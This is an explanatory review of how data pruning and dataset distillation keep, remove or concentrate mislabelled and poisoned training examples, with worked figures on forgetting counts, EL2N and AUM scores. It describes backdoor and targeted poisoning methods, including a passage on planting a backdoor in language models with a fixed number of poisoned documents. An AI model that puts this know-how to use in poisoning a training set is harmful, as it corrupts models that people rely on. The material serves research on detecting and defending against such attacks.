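# How coreset selection and dataset distillation treat poisoned and mislabelled training data

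## Bad training samples and the two ways of shrinking a dataset

Coreset selection and dataset distillation both replace a large training set with a small one. Coreset selection, also called data pruning, keeps a subset of the real examples, sometimes weighted. Dataset distillation, also called dataset condensation, produces a small set of synthetic examples. People use both mainly to save resources. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) gives computation time, memory and energy as the reasons for pruning, and *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (Liu and Du, 2025) gives much the same reasons for distilling.

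Large training sets usually contain errors, and some have been deliberately poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, write that checking them by hand is infeasible and that developers often train on data without any security guarantee. A method that discards most of a dataset may remove the bad samples, keep them in proportion or concentrate them, whether or not it was designed with them in mind. The outcome depends a good deal on the kind of bad sample. A wrong label usually makes an example hard for a network to learn, while the hidden signal in a backdoor attack often makes one easy to learn, so a rule that removes one kind can keep the other.

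### Wrong labels

A mislabelled sample is a training example whose label is wrong by accident, not because of an attacker. The simplest model of such errors is symmetric noise, in which each label is wrong with the same fixed probability and every wrong class is equally likely. With ten classes and a 20% error rate, a picture of a dog has an 80% chance of the label "dog" and about a 2.2% chance of each of the other nine. Asymmetric noise is systematic. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) defines it as label flips between categories that look alike, with probabilities that depend on the two classes and not on the individual picture. A network can only memorise random errors one at a time, because they have nothing in common, but a thousand trucks labelled "automobile" form a consistent pattern that it can learn like any other.

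Human annotators make a mixture of errors. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Three workers labelled each image, and all three agreed on 60.27% of the images. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time. Taking a majority vote reduced the error rate to 9.03%, while choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one raised it to 40.21%. Workers confused trucks and automobiles with each other far more often than other classes, at a rate of roughly 25–30%.

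Wei and colleagues also found that errors depended on the individual image, which neither textbook model allows for. This is usually called instance-dependent noise. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, explain that ambiguous or degraded images are mislabelled more often than clear ones. Real label errors therefore tend to occur on images that were already difficult.

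The CIFAR-10 figures, which come from paid workers quickly labelling images 32 pixels wide, overstate how often published labels are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels are wrong in the test sets of ten popular benchmarks.

### Poisoned samples

A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to change what the trained model does. The definition depends on intent, since an attacker who simply flips labels can produce samples that look exactly like accidental errors. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists label flipping as a basic way to degrade a model, but it may need a large share of the data and causes a visible drop in accuracy. Backdoors and targeted poisoning are much harder to notice because they leave accuracy nearly intact.

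A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger pattern and a target class chosen by the attacker. It has no effect on ordinary inputs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea in *BadNets*, with networks that matched the state of the art on the user's own validation data but misbehaved on inputs the attacker had picked. In the standard attack, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to the target class. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls this a dirty-label attack.

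Dirty-label samples are usually also mislabelled, since the picture shows one thing and the label names another. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that this mismatch makes them easier to detect. They hid 100 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and ranked the whole set by that classifier's loss, which measures how badly its prediction fits the label. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

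But that classifier was trained on data without the trigger. A model trained on the poisoned set learns the patch as a shortcut, and Zhao and Wressnegger report that it quickly becomes confident about the poisoned samples. An image that is an outlier for the first model can therefore be an easy example for the second.

In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker puts the trigger on images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone, so a person comparing image and label finds no mismatch. Turner and colleagues found that a patch on correctly labelled images has very little effect, because the network can classify those images from their ordinary content. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack passed 50% success for only one class. Their working versions also alter the images to make the content harder to learn, which complicates the idea that backdoored samples are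 easy to learn. NIST adds that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

Targeted poisoning uses no trigger. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular test input and to behave normally otherwise. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with correctly labelled images. A single poisoned image was enough when the victim adapted an existing network to a new task, and about 50 made the attack reliable when the victim trained the whole network. Percentages are of little use for describing how pruning affects such a small attack, because if it depends on one image, that image is either kept or removed.

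### Choosing a subset

Moser and colleagues define coreset selection as finding the subset, within a given size limit, that gives a model trained on it the lowest possible expected loss on fresh data. Nobody can solve this exactly for a real dataset, because it would mean training a model on every candidate subset. Even an exact solution would offer little protection from backdoors. Fresh data from the ordinary distribution contain no triggers, so a backdoor that doesn't change the model's behaviour on normal inputs doesn't raise the expected loss. Wrong labels do raise it, at least where they hurt accuracy.

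Actual methods replace the ideal aim with a simpler one. The baseline is a random draw, which is surprisingly hard to beat. In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared 11 selectors, counting the time each spent selecting. Across sixteen budget comparisons on two datasets, the best result always came from a class-balanced random subset, a random subset redrawn during training, or the full dataset. More elaborate methods remain popular, and most pursue one of three aims.

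Some coreset selection methods keep the hard examples, because easy examples are thought to repeat one another while hard ones carry the information. They rank the data by a difficulty score measured during training, such as how often the network forgets an example it had already got right. This works only if the subset is fairly large. When Liu and Han kept 5% of CIFAR-10 by a hardest-first rule based on errors early in training, the model reached 14.98% accuracy, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, while the worst of 30 random subsets reached 55.52%. When at least half the data was kept, ranking by forgetting often gave the best results, though the methods performed similarly.

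The opposite rule keeps the examples that a short training run learns first. *Useful to Whom?* (Liu, Yin and Han, 2026) compares such an easy-first rule with one that aims for coverage, using low-resolution images from 100 classes. With 40 images per class, the easy subset gave 27.1% accuracy and the coverage subset 23.3%, but with 130 per class, the easy subset gave 42.7% and the coverage subset 48.0%. The coverage subset overtook the easy one at 57 images per class for one common network and at 85 for a version twice as wide, trained on the same subsets. So the rule that looks best on accuracy, and with it the kind of bad sample that gets through, can depend on the size of the subset and on the network.

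The third aim is coverage, which means that every example in the full set should have a chosen one nearby. Moser and colleagues measure coverage as the share of the data distribution that lies within a fixed distance of at least one chosen example. K-centre greedy repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything chosen so far. Herding, the coverage rule in the comparison above, picks examples so that the average of their features (the network's internal description of an image) stays close to the average over the full data.

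Most of these rules need a trained network before they can discard anything. In Liu and Han's benchmark, the network that supplies the scores and features is trained on the same dataset it helps prune. If that dataset contains poisoned examples, the network has already learned from them before it ranks any examples.

### Synthesising a replacement

Dataset distillation has a similar goal. In the original formulation, as Liu and Du describe it, an optimiser adjusts a small synthetic set until a network trained only on that set has a low loss on the full original data. Later methods mostly replace this computationally intensive loop with a matching task, in which training on the synthetic set has to resemble training on the real one in some measurable way.

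Dataset distillation is judged against the original dataset, whereas the ideal version of coreset selection is judged against fresh data. If 5% of the original dataset consists of triggered images with the target label, encoding the trigger can help a synthetic set do well by distillation's measure. Whether the trigger survives compression has to be tested, and Liu and Du list robustness to backdoor attacks among the field's open problems.

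Distillation also changes how researchers can measure the influence of bad samples. A coreset consists of original examples, so a researcher who knows which ones are bad can count how many remain. A synthetic image may draw on many originals and correspond to none of them, so the only general test is to train a model on the distilled set and look at how it behaves.

### Measuring what survives

Two measures describe the trained model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues compute the latter only over inputs from other classes, because a classifier without a backdoor would otherwise score around 10% on a test set with ten equal classes. A backdoored model can score high on both measures, so a developer who picks a selection rule by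 clean accuracy may get no warning of the backdoor.

The remaining measures describe the subset. The poisoning rate is the share of poisoned samples in a set, before or after selection, and the mislabelling rate is the share of samples with wrong labels. The keep fraction is the size of the subset divided by the size of the full training set. Papers often give the pruning ratio instead, which is one minus the keep fraction. Zhao and Wressnegger at one point divide by the number of clean samples only, which gives a slightly higher number. The enrichment factor is the poisoning or mislabelling rate after selection divided by the rate before. A factor above 1 means that bad samples make up a larger share of the subset than of the full set, and a factor below 1 means they make up a smaller share.

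For example, a training set of 50,000 images, 2,500 of them poisoned, has a poisoning rate of 5%, and a rule that keeps 20,000 of the images has a keep fraction of 40%.

| What the rule does | Poisons kept | Poisoning rate after | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes every poison | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Keeps one poison in five | 500 | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| Chooses at random | about 1,000 | about 5% | about 1 |
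| Keeps 64% of the poisons | 1,600 | 8% | 1.6 |
| Keeps every poison | 2,500 | 12.5% | 2.5 |

With random selection, the number of poisons kept would rarely differ from 1,000 by more than 50. If a rule keeps a share $s$ of the poisons and a share $f$ of all images, the enrichment factor is $s/f$. Since $s$ cannot exceed 1, the factor cannot exceed $1/f$. This gives the ceiling of 2.5 when $f$ is 0.4, and the ceiling would be 10 if the rule kept only a tenth of the data.

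The maximum enrichment factor is lower when the coreset is too small to hold all the bad samples. In the worst set of human labels for CIFAR-10, 20,105 of the 50,000 labels (40.21%) are wrong. At worst, a selection rule could fill a 20,000-image coreset entirely with mislabelled images, for an enrichment factor of just under 2.5.

Class quotas also affect how many poisoned images a selection rule can keep. Suppose the 50,000 images began as ten classes of 5,000, and the attacker relabelled 2,500 images from the other nine classes as the target class. The target class now has 7,500 images, a third of them poisoned. Randomly selecting 2,000 images from each class would keep about 667 poisoned images, or 3.3% of the selection, and no rule under that quota could keep more than 2,000. But a quota also forces a rule to keep selecting from the class that contains the poison, which is why Zhao and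 Wressnegger did not use one.

In the fourth row of the table, the rule has removed 900 poisons, but the poisoning rate has still gone up because the rule removed a larger share of the clean images. Selection can increase the share of poisons but never their number. It is not obvious which matters more to the attacker. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with a fixed number of planted documents in the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to install a backdoor at every model size, although they made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

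Image classifiers may well behave differently, since they usually train on the same images many times. But if the count matters for them too, the 500 poisons left in the second row could be enough for the attack to succeed, even though the enrichment factor looks good. Studies of pruning under attack therefore need to report both the number and the rate of surviving poisons, and preferably the attack success rate of a model trained on the pruned dataset.

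## Forgetting events and other difficulty scores: why wrong labels survive pruning

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the most widely used difficulty scores. The score counts forgetting events, which occur when a network misclassifies an example that it had classified correctly earlier in training. Some examples are forgotten many times and others never are.

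### Counting forgetting events

Networks train on small random batches, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The algorithm runs alongside ordinary training:

1. Give every training example a counter set to 0, and record its last result as "wrong".
2. Draw a batch and check whether the network currently classifies each example in it correctly.
3. If an example's last result was "right" and the new one is "wrong", add 1 to its counter.
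4. Store the new results, update the network on the batch, and return to step 2 until training ends.
5. Sort the examples by their counters, breaking ties at random. Treat any example that the network never got right as if the network had forgotten it infinitely often.

Pruning then removes the examples with the lowest forgetting counts. These counts are lower bounds, because the algorithm checks an example only when it appears in a batch and misses any forgetting between checks.

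Three short histories show why step 5 matters. In each one, 1 stands for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

| Example | Eight presentations | Counter | Value used for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnt and never forgotten | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten twice | 0 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Never learnt | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | infinite |

An example's forgetting count can rise only after the network has classified it correctly at least once. Examples that the network learns and never forgets therefore finish on 0, as do examples it never learns, and without the special rule, pruning would discard both together. With the rule, never-learnt examples are the last to be pruned. A wrong label is a common reason for a network never to learn an example, so the rule can determine whether many mislabelled samples survive pruning.

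Toneva and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. In all five runs, the network learnt the same 15,628 images (31.3% of the training set) and never forgot them. These tend to be obvious pictures, such as a plane against a clear sky, while the most forgotten ones are odd or ambiguous. The share of unforgettable images was 91.7% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 7.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a tenth as many images in each. How often each image was forgotten was similar between runs, with an average correlation of 0.89. When the researchers removed the least forgotten 30% of CIFAR-10 and retrained, test accuracy was about the same as with the full set, whereas removing images at random made it drop quickly.

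They then changed the labels of 20% of the images at random and counted again. The most forgotten examples were the mislabelled ones, none of which was unforgettable. The same images had far fewer forgetting events under their original labels, so the labels must have caused the difference.

Toneva and colleagues took this as evidence that heavily forgotten examples are atypical of their class. They did not prune the noisy dataset, but their result implies that a rule removing only unforgettable examples would remove no wrong labels. If such a rule discards 30% of a dataset in which 20% of the labels are wrong, 28.6% of the remaining labels are wrong. That is an enrichment factor of 1.43, the highest possible at this keep fraction.

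In a natural example from CIFAR-100, the 36 images that the network forgot most often all appear more than once in the training set under different labels. One picture appears as both "girl" and "baby", and one tree as both "oak" and "willow". No network can get both copies right at once, so a ranking meant to find the most valuable images puts these contradictory pairs at the top.

### Scoring the size of the error

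Forgetting counts are slow to collect, and on CIFAR-10 the ranking settles only after about 75 epochs. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) looked for a score that works within the first few epochs. They began by asking how much a single example can affect what the network learns about the others.

Each example in a batch contributes a gradient, which is the direction and amount by which it pulls the network's weights. Suppose training leaves out example $j$, with image $x_j$ and label $y_j$, for one step. Paul and colleagues showed that this changes the speed at which the loss on any other example falls by at most

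$$c\,\lVert g_t(x_j, y_j)\rVert,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the omitted example at time $t$, and $c$ does not depend on which example training leaves out. An example with a short gradient therefore cannot matter much at that step. The GraNd score (from "gradient norm") is the average length of the gradient over many separately trained networks:

$$\text{GraNd}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_t(x,y)\rVert_2 .$$

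The EL2N score ("error L2 norm") is a cheaper approximation. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, $p_t(x)$, and the label can be written in the same form, as a one-hot vector $y$ with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other. Under the usual training loss, the gradient combines the error vector $p_t(x) - y$ with a factor for how strongly each output depends on the weights. If that factor is about equally large for all classes and examples, and the classes pull the weights in unrelated directions, then only the length of the error vector matters:

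$$\text{EL2N}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_t(x) - y\rVert_2 .$$

Paul and colleagues averaged this score over ten networks, usually after 10 or 20 epochs of a 200-epoch schedule. With ten classes, a network that gives every class a probability of 10% has an error of 0.9 on the labelled class and 0.1 on each of the other nine, so the score is $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.95$. A network that gives some other class a probability of 100% has an error of 1 on both that class and the labelled class, so it gets the maximum score, $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

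| The network's prediction | EL2N |
|---|---|
| 99% on the labelled class, the rest spread evenly | 0.01 |
| 50% on the labelled class, 50% on one other | 0.71 |
| 10% on every class | 0.95 |
| 90% on one other class, the rest spread evenly | 1.34 |
| 100% on one other class | 1.41 |

A clear picture of a dog with the label "ship" belongs in the last two rows, provided the network has already learnt what dogs look like from other images. It scores higher than a strange but correctly labelled dog on which the network's prediction is uncertain. When Paul and colleagues randomised 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the affected images tended to score higher than the rest, and higher than they had before. But if the network splits its probability equally between "truck" and "automobile", the picture scores 0.71 under either label. EL2N should therefore be much less sensitive to the mix-ups that human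 annotators make most often than to random errors.

EL2N also has to be measured early in training. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, trained networks to completion on CIFAR-10 with various kinds of label error, and by the end they had memorised 56–97% of the wrong labels. EL2N measured at that point would be low for most mislabelled images, so they would look easy.

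Paul and colleagues originally reported that GraNd worked even before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce this result and traced it to a software bug. When the code tried to load the network's state at step 0, the software loaded the latest saved state instead, so the "untrained" networks had already been trained. When computed correctly, GraNd at initialisation does no better than random pruning and mostly reflects how large an image's pixel values are. Kirsch confirmed the results for EL2N and found that GraNd from later in training performs about as well. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper.

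An untrained network has not been trained on any labels, so in theory its GraNd scores cannot depend on whether the labels are right. Paul and colleagues tried three variants of their scores that ignore the label. When they kept half of CIFAR-10, only the scores that used the label were clearly better than random selection. EL2N is therefore useful for pruning because it is sensitive to labels, and the same sensitivity gives mislabelled examples high scores.

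The bound behind GraNd has the same weakness. It limits how much an example can change the loss on other examples, but doesn't show whether that loss rises or falls. A mislabelled example can therefore change the weights a lot in a harmful direction and still count as important.

### The case for keeping hard examples

The usual reason for keeping hard examples is that they carry more information, and *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) also gives this reason. It justifies keeping the highest-scoring examples only if easy examples are redundant, value keeps rising with difficulty, a ranking made on the full dataset stays valid for a small subset, and the labels are right.

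There is good evidence that many easy examples are redundant, at least in small benchmark datasets. Paul and colleagues discarded half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and about a quarter of CIFAR-100 with little or no loss. But discarding this many examples at random also does fairly little harm to accuracy. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, removed 40% of CIFAR-10 with almost no loss, and the difficulty scores were only about 2 percentage points better than random selection. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, seems to have less redundancy. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, compared existing scores on it and found that only a few could match full-data accuracy with about 80% of the images. They suggest that the curators of ImageNet had already filtered out many uninformative images.

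The highest-scoring images can be less useful for training than those ranked just below them. Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N and trained on a window containing 40% of the images, which they moved in steps from the easiest images to the hardest. Accuracy improved until the window included the very highest scores. The best window left out roughly the top 500 images, and more when 10% of the labels were randomised. Toneva and colleagues found a similar reversal when they removed 5,000 images at a time. Removing images that were forgotten more often generally hurt performance more, but the trend reversed for the most forgotten images, which suggests that some of them were making the model worse. The benefit of dropping the top scores depends on the size of the subset, and it disappeared when Paul and colleagues kept 50% of the original dataset instead of 40%.

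The ranking holds up worst in small subsets, as Liu and Han also found. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, measured test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, where the full dataset gave 95.3%:

| Keep fraction | Random | Most forgotten | Highest EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94.4% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
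| 50% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| 30% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| 20% | 88.3% | 75.5% | 74.7% |
| 10% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 38.7% |

Paul and colleagues think accuracy collapses at the smallest keep fractions because a subset of only the hardest images can miss an entire group that makes up a good part of the test set. An easy picture of a frog is redundant while there are a thousand like it, but not once the rule has removed all of them. Cho and colleagues' results support this explanation. At a keep fraction of 10%, they used the same EL2N scores but sampled the subset at random, favouring easier images, and accuracy rose from 38.7% to 87.0%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues, more pessimistically, that score-based pruning is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less.

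### Abundant and scarce data

Sorscher and colleagues worked out in theory when a pruning rule should keep hard examples and when it should keep easy ones. They used the perceptron, a simple classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. A "teacher" perceptron with weights $T$ gives each random point $x$ the label $y = \text{sign}(T \cdot x)$, and a "student" perceptron has to recover the teacher's boundary from the labelled points.

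To prune the points, they briefly train a probe student, with weights $J$, and compute a margin for each point:

$$m = y\,(J \cdot x).$$

A point with a large positive margin lies well inside its own class and is easy, while one with a small margin is close to the boundary and hard. They keep the fraction $f$ of points with the smallest margins and train a new student on those alone.

Which points are best to keep depends on how many there are per weight. With few points, keeping the easy ones works better than choosing at random, and keeping the hard ones works worse. With many points, the order reverses. Easy points show roughly where the boundary runs, and a student without that information overfits to the details. Once there are enough points to locate the boundary roughly, the hard ones refine it. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch when they trained ResNet-18 on subsets of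 CIFAR-10 chosen by EL2N.

With random selection, the student's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of points. If the rule keeps hard points, and keeps a smaller fraction of them as the original dataset grows, the error can fall at least exponentially with the size of the pruned set. This result made the case for aggressive pruning look strong.

The gain from pruning depends on the probe's accuracy. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees from the teacher's, then with plentiful data, keeping fewer than 24% of the points gains nothing. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

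But the theory has no wrong labels, since the teacher labels every point. If the probe matches the teacher exactly, a correctly labelled point has margin $|T \cdot x|$, which is never negative. Flipping the label changes the margin to $-|T \cdot x|$. For example, a correctly labelled point close to the boundary might have a margin of 0.1, and one far from it a margin of 2. A mislabelled point as far away as the second would have a margin of −2, so a rule that keeps the smallest margins would select it first. Among mislabelled points, the rule selects those farthest from the boundary first, and these have the most obviously wrong labels. With wrong labels in the data, a small margin no longer means that a point is close to the boundary, which was the reason for keeping it.

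More data makes the problem worse. According to the theory, the fraction of examples kept should shrink as the dataset grows, but the share of wrong labels stays the same if the new data is of the same quality. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the probe is accurate, a rule that keeps the hardest 5% of examples would keep only wrong labels.

A score that ignores labels would avoid this. Sorscher and colleagues also built one, in which an image counts as hard if it is far from the nearest cluster centre in the features of a network trained without labels. On ImageNet it did as well as the best label-based score as long as at least 70–80% of the images were kept. Random label errors cannot affect such a score, so they should survive in about their original proportion. Human errors would probably still become more common in the subset, because people mislabel difficult images more often.

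### Pruning a dataset with 30% wrong labels

Freese and Theunissen noticed that the papers that introduced the forgetting and EL2N scores both say wrong labels get higher scores, yet recommend removing low-scoring examples first. They tested both scores on three datasets: 10,000 synthetic points drawn from ten overlapping clusters in 100 dimensions, 55,000 images from MNIST and 45,000 from CIFAR-10. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on the synthetic data and MNIST, and VGG-16, an older but much larger image network, on CIFAR-10. They averaged each score over ten networks, counting forgetting events over 200 epochs and measuring EL2N after 20. They then pruned each dataset in steps of 1% (5% for CIFAR-10) until almost no examples were left, training three new networks at every step.

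With correct labels, pruning the easiest examples first could remove about 40% of the synthetic data, 90% of MNIST and 40% of CIFAR-10 before accuracy fell noticeably. Removing the hardest examples first gave similar results at moderate levels of pruning. At extreme levels it worked better than removing the easiest first, but random pruning worked better than either.

Next they replaced 30% of the training labels with other labels chosen at random. With either score, pruning the lowest-scoring examples first then made accuracy collapse on all three datasets. The mislabelled examples had moved towards the top of the ranking, so they tended to be pruned last. If all 13,500 wrong labels in the CIFAR-10 set had been at the very top, they would have made up 60% of the remaining data after pruning half the examples, and 100% after pruning 70%. The actual rankings tended in this direction but did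 not separate the wrong labels as cleanly.

Reversing the order, so that the highest-scoring examples were removed first, fixed most of the problem. Accuracy held up and even improved at first. Freese and Theunissen compared this method with an oracle, a procedure that knows which labels are wrong. It removes the mislabelled examples first, in random order, and then removes correctly labelled examples at random. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reversed EL2N gave about the same accuracy as the oracle, which suggests that the top of the EL2N ranking consisted largely of mislabelled examples. Matching the oracle doesn't make reversed EL2N the best possible rule, because the oracle doesn't try to pick which correctly labelled examples to keep.

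The experiment probably makes wrong labels look easier to find than they usually are. Freese and Theunissen warn that artificial errors may give overly optimistic results, and they did not test anything as large as ImageNet. In their rankings, examples that were already among the hardest tended to move down after receiving a wrong label. Real annotation errors often affect these difficult images, so they should be less likely to appear at the top of the list than random errors on clear images.

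### Better detection, worse pruning

Horváth and colleagues proved that the outcome is unavoidable for any score that detects wrong labels well enough. They measure detection by the AUROC, $A$, the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled example scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. $A$ is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one.

The proof only involves counting pairs. Let $N$ be the number of examples, $\varepsilon$ the share with wrong labels, $f$ the keep fraction, and $cN$ the number of mislabelled examples that the rule keeps. It then keeps $(f - c)N$ correct examples and discards $(\varepsilon - c)N$ mislabelled ones. As the rule keeps the highest scores, each of those kept correct examples outranks each of those discarded mislabelled ones, and every such pair counts against the detector. The total number of pairs in the wrong order is $(1-A)\,\varepsilon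 N(1-\varepsilon)N$, so

$$(f - c)(\varepsilon - c) \le (1 - A)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

Random selection keeps wrong labels in proportion, so $c = f\varepsilon$. Substituting this into the formula and cancelling gives $f(1-f) \le 1 - A$. If the AUROC is above $1 - f(1-f)$, the rule must therefore keep more wrong labels than random selection, whatever the error rate. The threshold is 0.75 for a rule that keeps half the data and 0.81 for one that keeps a quarter.

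Real scores easily exceed this threshold. Horváth and colleagues gave wrong labels to the quarter of CIFAR-10 with the largest gradients, which is close to a worst case. The loss of a single briefly trained network had an AUROC of 0.93, and the average loss of three networks had 0.98. At those values, keeping the highest-scoring examples raises the proportion of wrong labels at any keep fraction between 8% and 92%. Averaging over more networks is standard practice because it makes scores more reliable, but here it also keeps more wrong labels. When Horváth and colleagues ranked examples by their average position across networks, the AUROC rose from 0.90 with two networks to 0.98 with 32.

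In that setting, the quarter with the highest EL2N was 86.6% mislabelled, an enrichment factor of about 3.5 out of a possible 4. A network trained on it reached 9.4% accuracy, slightly below chance, compared with 74.7% for a random quarter. The rule also did badly under milder noise. With 10% of labels changed at random, the EL2N subset gave 27.5% accuracy and the random one 81.8%. Poor coverage can't explain much of this gap, because the same rule at the same keep fraction reached 83.6% with clean labels, only about 4 points below random.

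EL2N also collapsed on the CIFAR-10 labels that Wei and colleagues collected from online workers, so the failure isn't limited to artificial noise. On Food-101, where the labels on food photographs are more often ambiguous than plainly wrong, Horváth and colleagues found that EL2N trailed random selection by a smaller margin, 8.4 points.

### Why studies disagree about forgetting

The evidence on forgetting counts is less consistent. They failed as badly as EL2N in Freese and Theunissen's experiments. But Moser and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, forgetting stayed relatively stable while GraNd dropped sharply at intermediate pruning ratios. Horváth and colleagues found that when a quarter of the labels were wrong, the most forgotten quarter of CIFAR-10 was 30% mislabelled, only slightly worse than random. On CIFAR-100, the most forgotten quarter was 3.7% mislabelled,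 and training on it gave 61.9% accuracy, compared with 51.5% for a random quarter.

Cho and colleagues attribute this robustness to forgetting pruning both the easiest and the hardest examples. Raw counters do prune both, because they end on 0 for examples that the network never learnt, but the original ranking keeps those examples by putting them at the very top. Freese and Theunissen, who include the infinite value in their description of the score, got the collapse. The low contamination on CIFAR-100 seems more likely to come from raw counters.

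The length of the scoring run probably matters too. Horváth and colleagues took their counts from runs of at most 40 epochs, and a network is unlikely to have learnt many wrong labels by then, particularly with 100 classes. Over 200 epochs, it has time to learn a wrong label, forget it and relearn it, so even a raw count can become high. Two studies can therefore both prune "by forgetting" on the same data and get opposite results, one concentrating the wrong labels and the other removing most of them.

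Reversing the ranking gets around these details, but it can lower accuracy when the labels are clean. Horváth and colleagues also tested a rule that keeps the quarter of CIFAR-10 on which the network prefers the given label most clearly. When 25% of the labels were wrong, the subset was almost perfectly clean and gave 79.7% accuracy, 5 points better than a random subset. With clean labels it gave 80.6%, 7 points worse than random, because the rule had also discarded the informative hard examples. Whether to reverse the order therefore depends on how many labels are wrong. Developers often don't know this, so researchers have looked for scores that separate wrong labels from rare but correct examples. Reversal is also risky if someone may have poisoned the data, because backdoored samples are often among the easy examples it keeps.

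## Telling a wrong label from a rare or difficult example

An example can be hard for a network because its label is wrong, because it comes from a rare subgroup, such as an uncommon breed of dog, or because the picture is ambiguous even though its label is right. All of these raise a difficulty score, so the score alone doesn't show which one is responsible. A rule that removes the highest-scoring examples therefore removes correctly labelled but unusual ones along with the errors, which is why Horváth and colleagues lost 7 points of accuracy on clean labels when they kept only an easy quarter of CIFAR-10.

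To tell a wrong label from a rare or difficult example more reliably, a method needs evidence beyond how hard the example is to learn. Some methods get this evidence from how training progresses, and others from what the network learns from the rest of the data.

### Evidence from the learning curve

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, start from a picture of a bird with the label "dog". Every update on that picture pushes the network towards "dog", while updates on the correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird". The conflict is visible in the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier computes before it turns them into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the given label minus the highest logit of any other class, and the area under the margin (AUM) is its average over $T$ epochs:

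$$\text{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{i\neq y} z_i^{(t)}(x)\Big).$$

The mislabelled bird has a strong rival class for most of training, so its AUM is very negative. The margin has to be averaged over epochs because it fluctuates from one to the next, and the curves for clean and mislabelled images cross several times.

Pleiss and colleagues use deliberate errors to set the AUM cutoff, because a cutoff of zero would flag too many correct labels. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels wrong, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. In a dataset of $N$ examples and $c$ classes, they move $N/(c+1)$ random examples into an extra, fake class. The network can only memorise these fakes, so their AUMs indicate what to expect from wrong labels in that dataset. The method flags every other example whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of the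 fakes' AUMs. Training stops at the first drop in the learning rate, before the network has memorised much. A second run with different fakes checks the examples used as fakes in the first.

With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, removing the flagged images reduced test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for a network trained only on the correct labels. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, removing the 13% of images that the method flagged reduced error from 33.0% to 31.8%. Error should have risen if most of those images had been useful hard examples.

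AUM works much less well when the errors are systematic. Pleiss and colleagues tested this by moving each wrong label to the next class in a fixed order. The method still did well at a 20% error rate, but at 40% its test error was 41.3%, barely below the 43.7% of ordinary training. If 40% of birds have the label "dog", the network learns to give "dog" a probability of about 40% for any bird. The mislabelled birds then have higher margins than the fakes, so the cutoff misses them. Pleiss and colleagues think such extreme noise is uncommon in practice, but the method already missed many errors at 30%, which is close to the rate at which Wei and colleagues' online workers confused trucks and automobiles.

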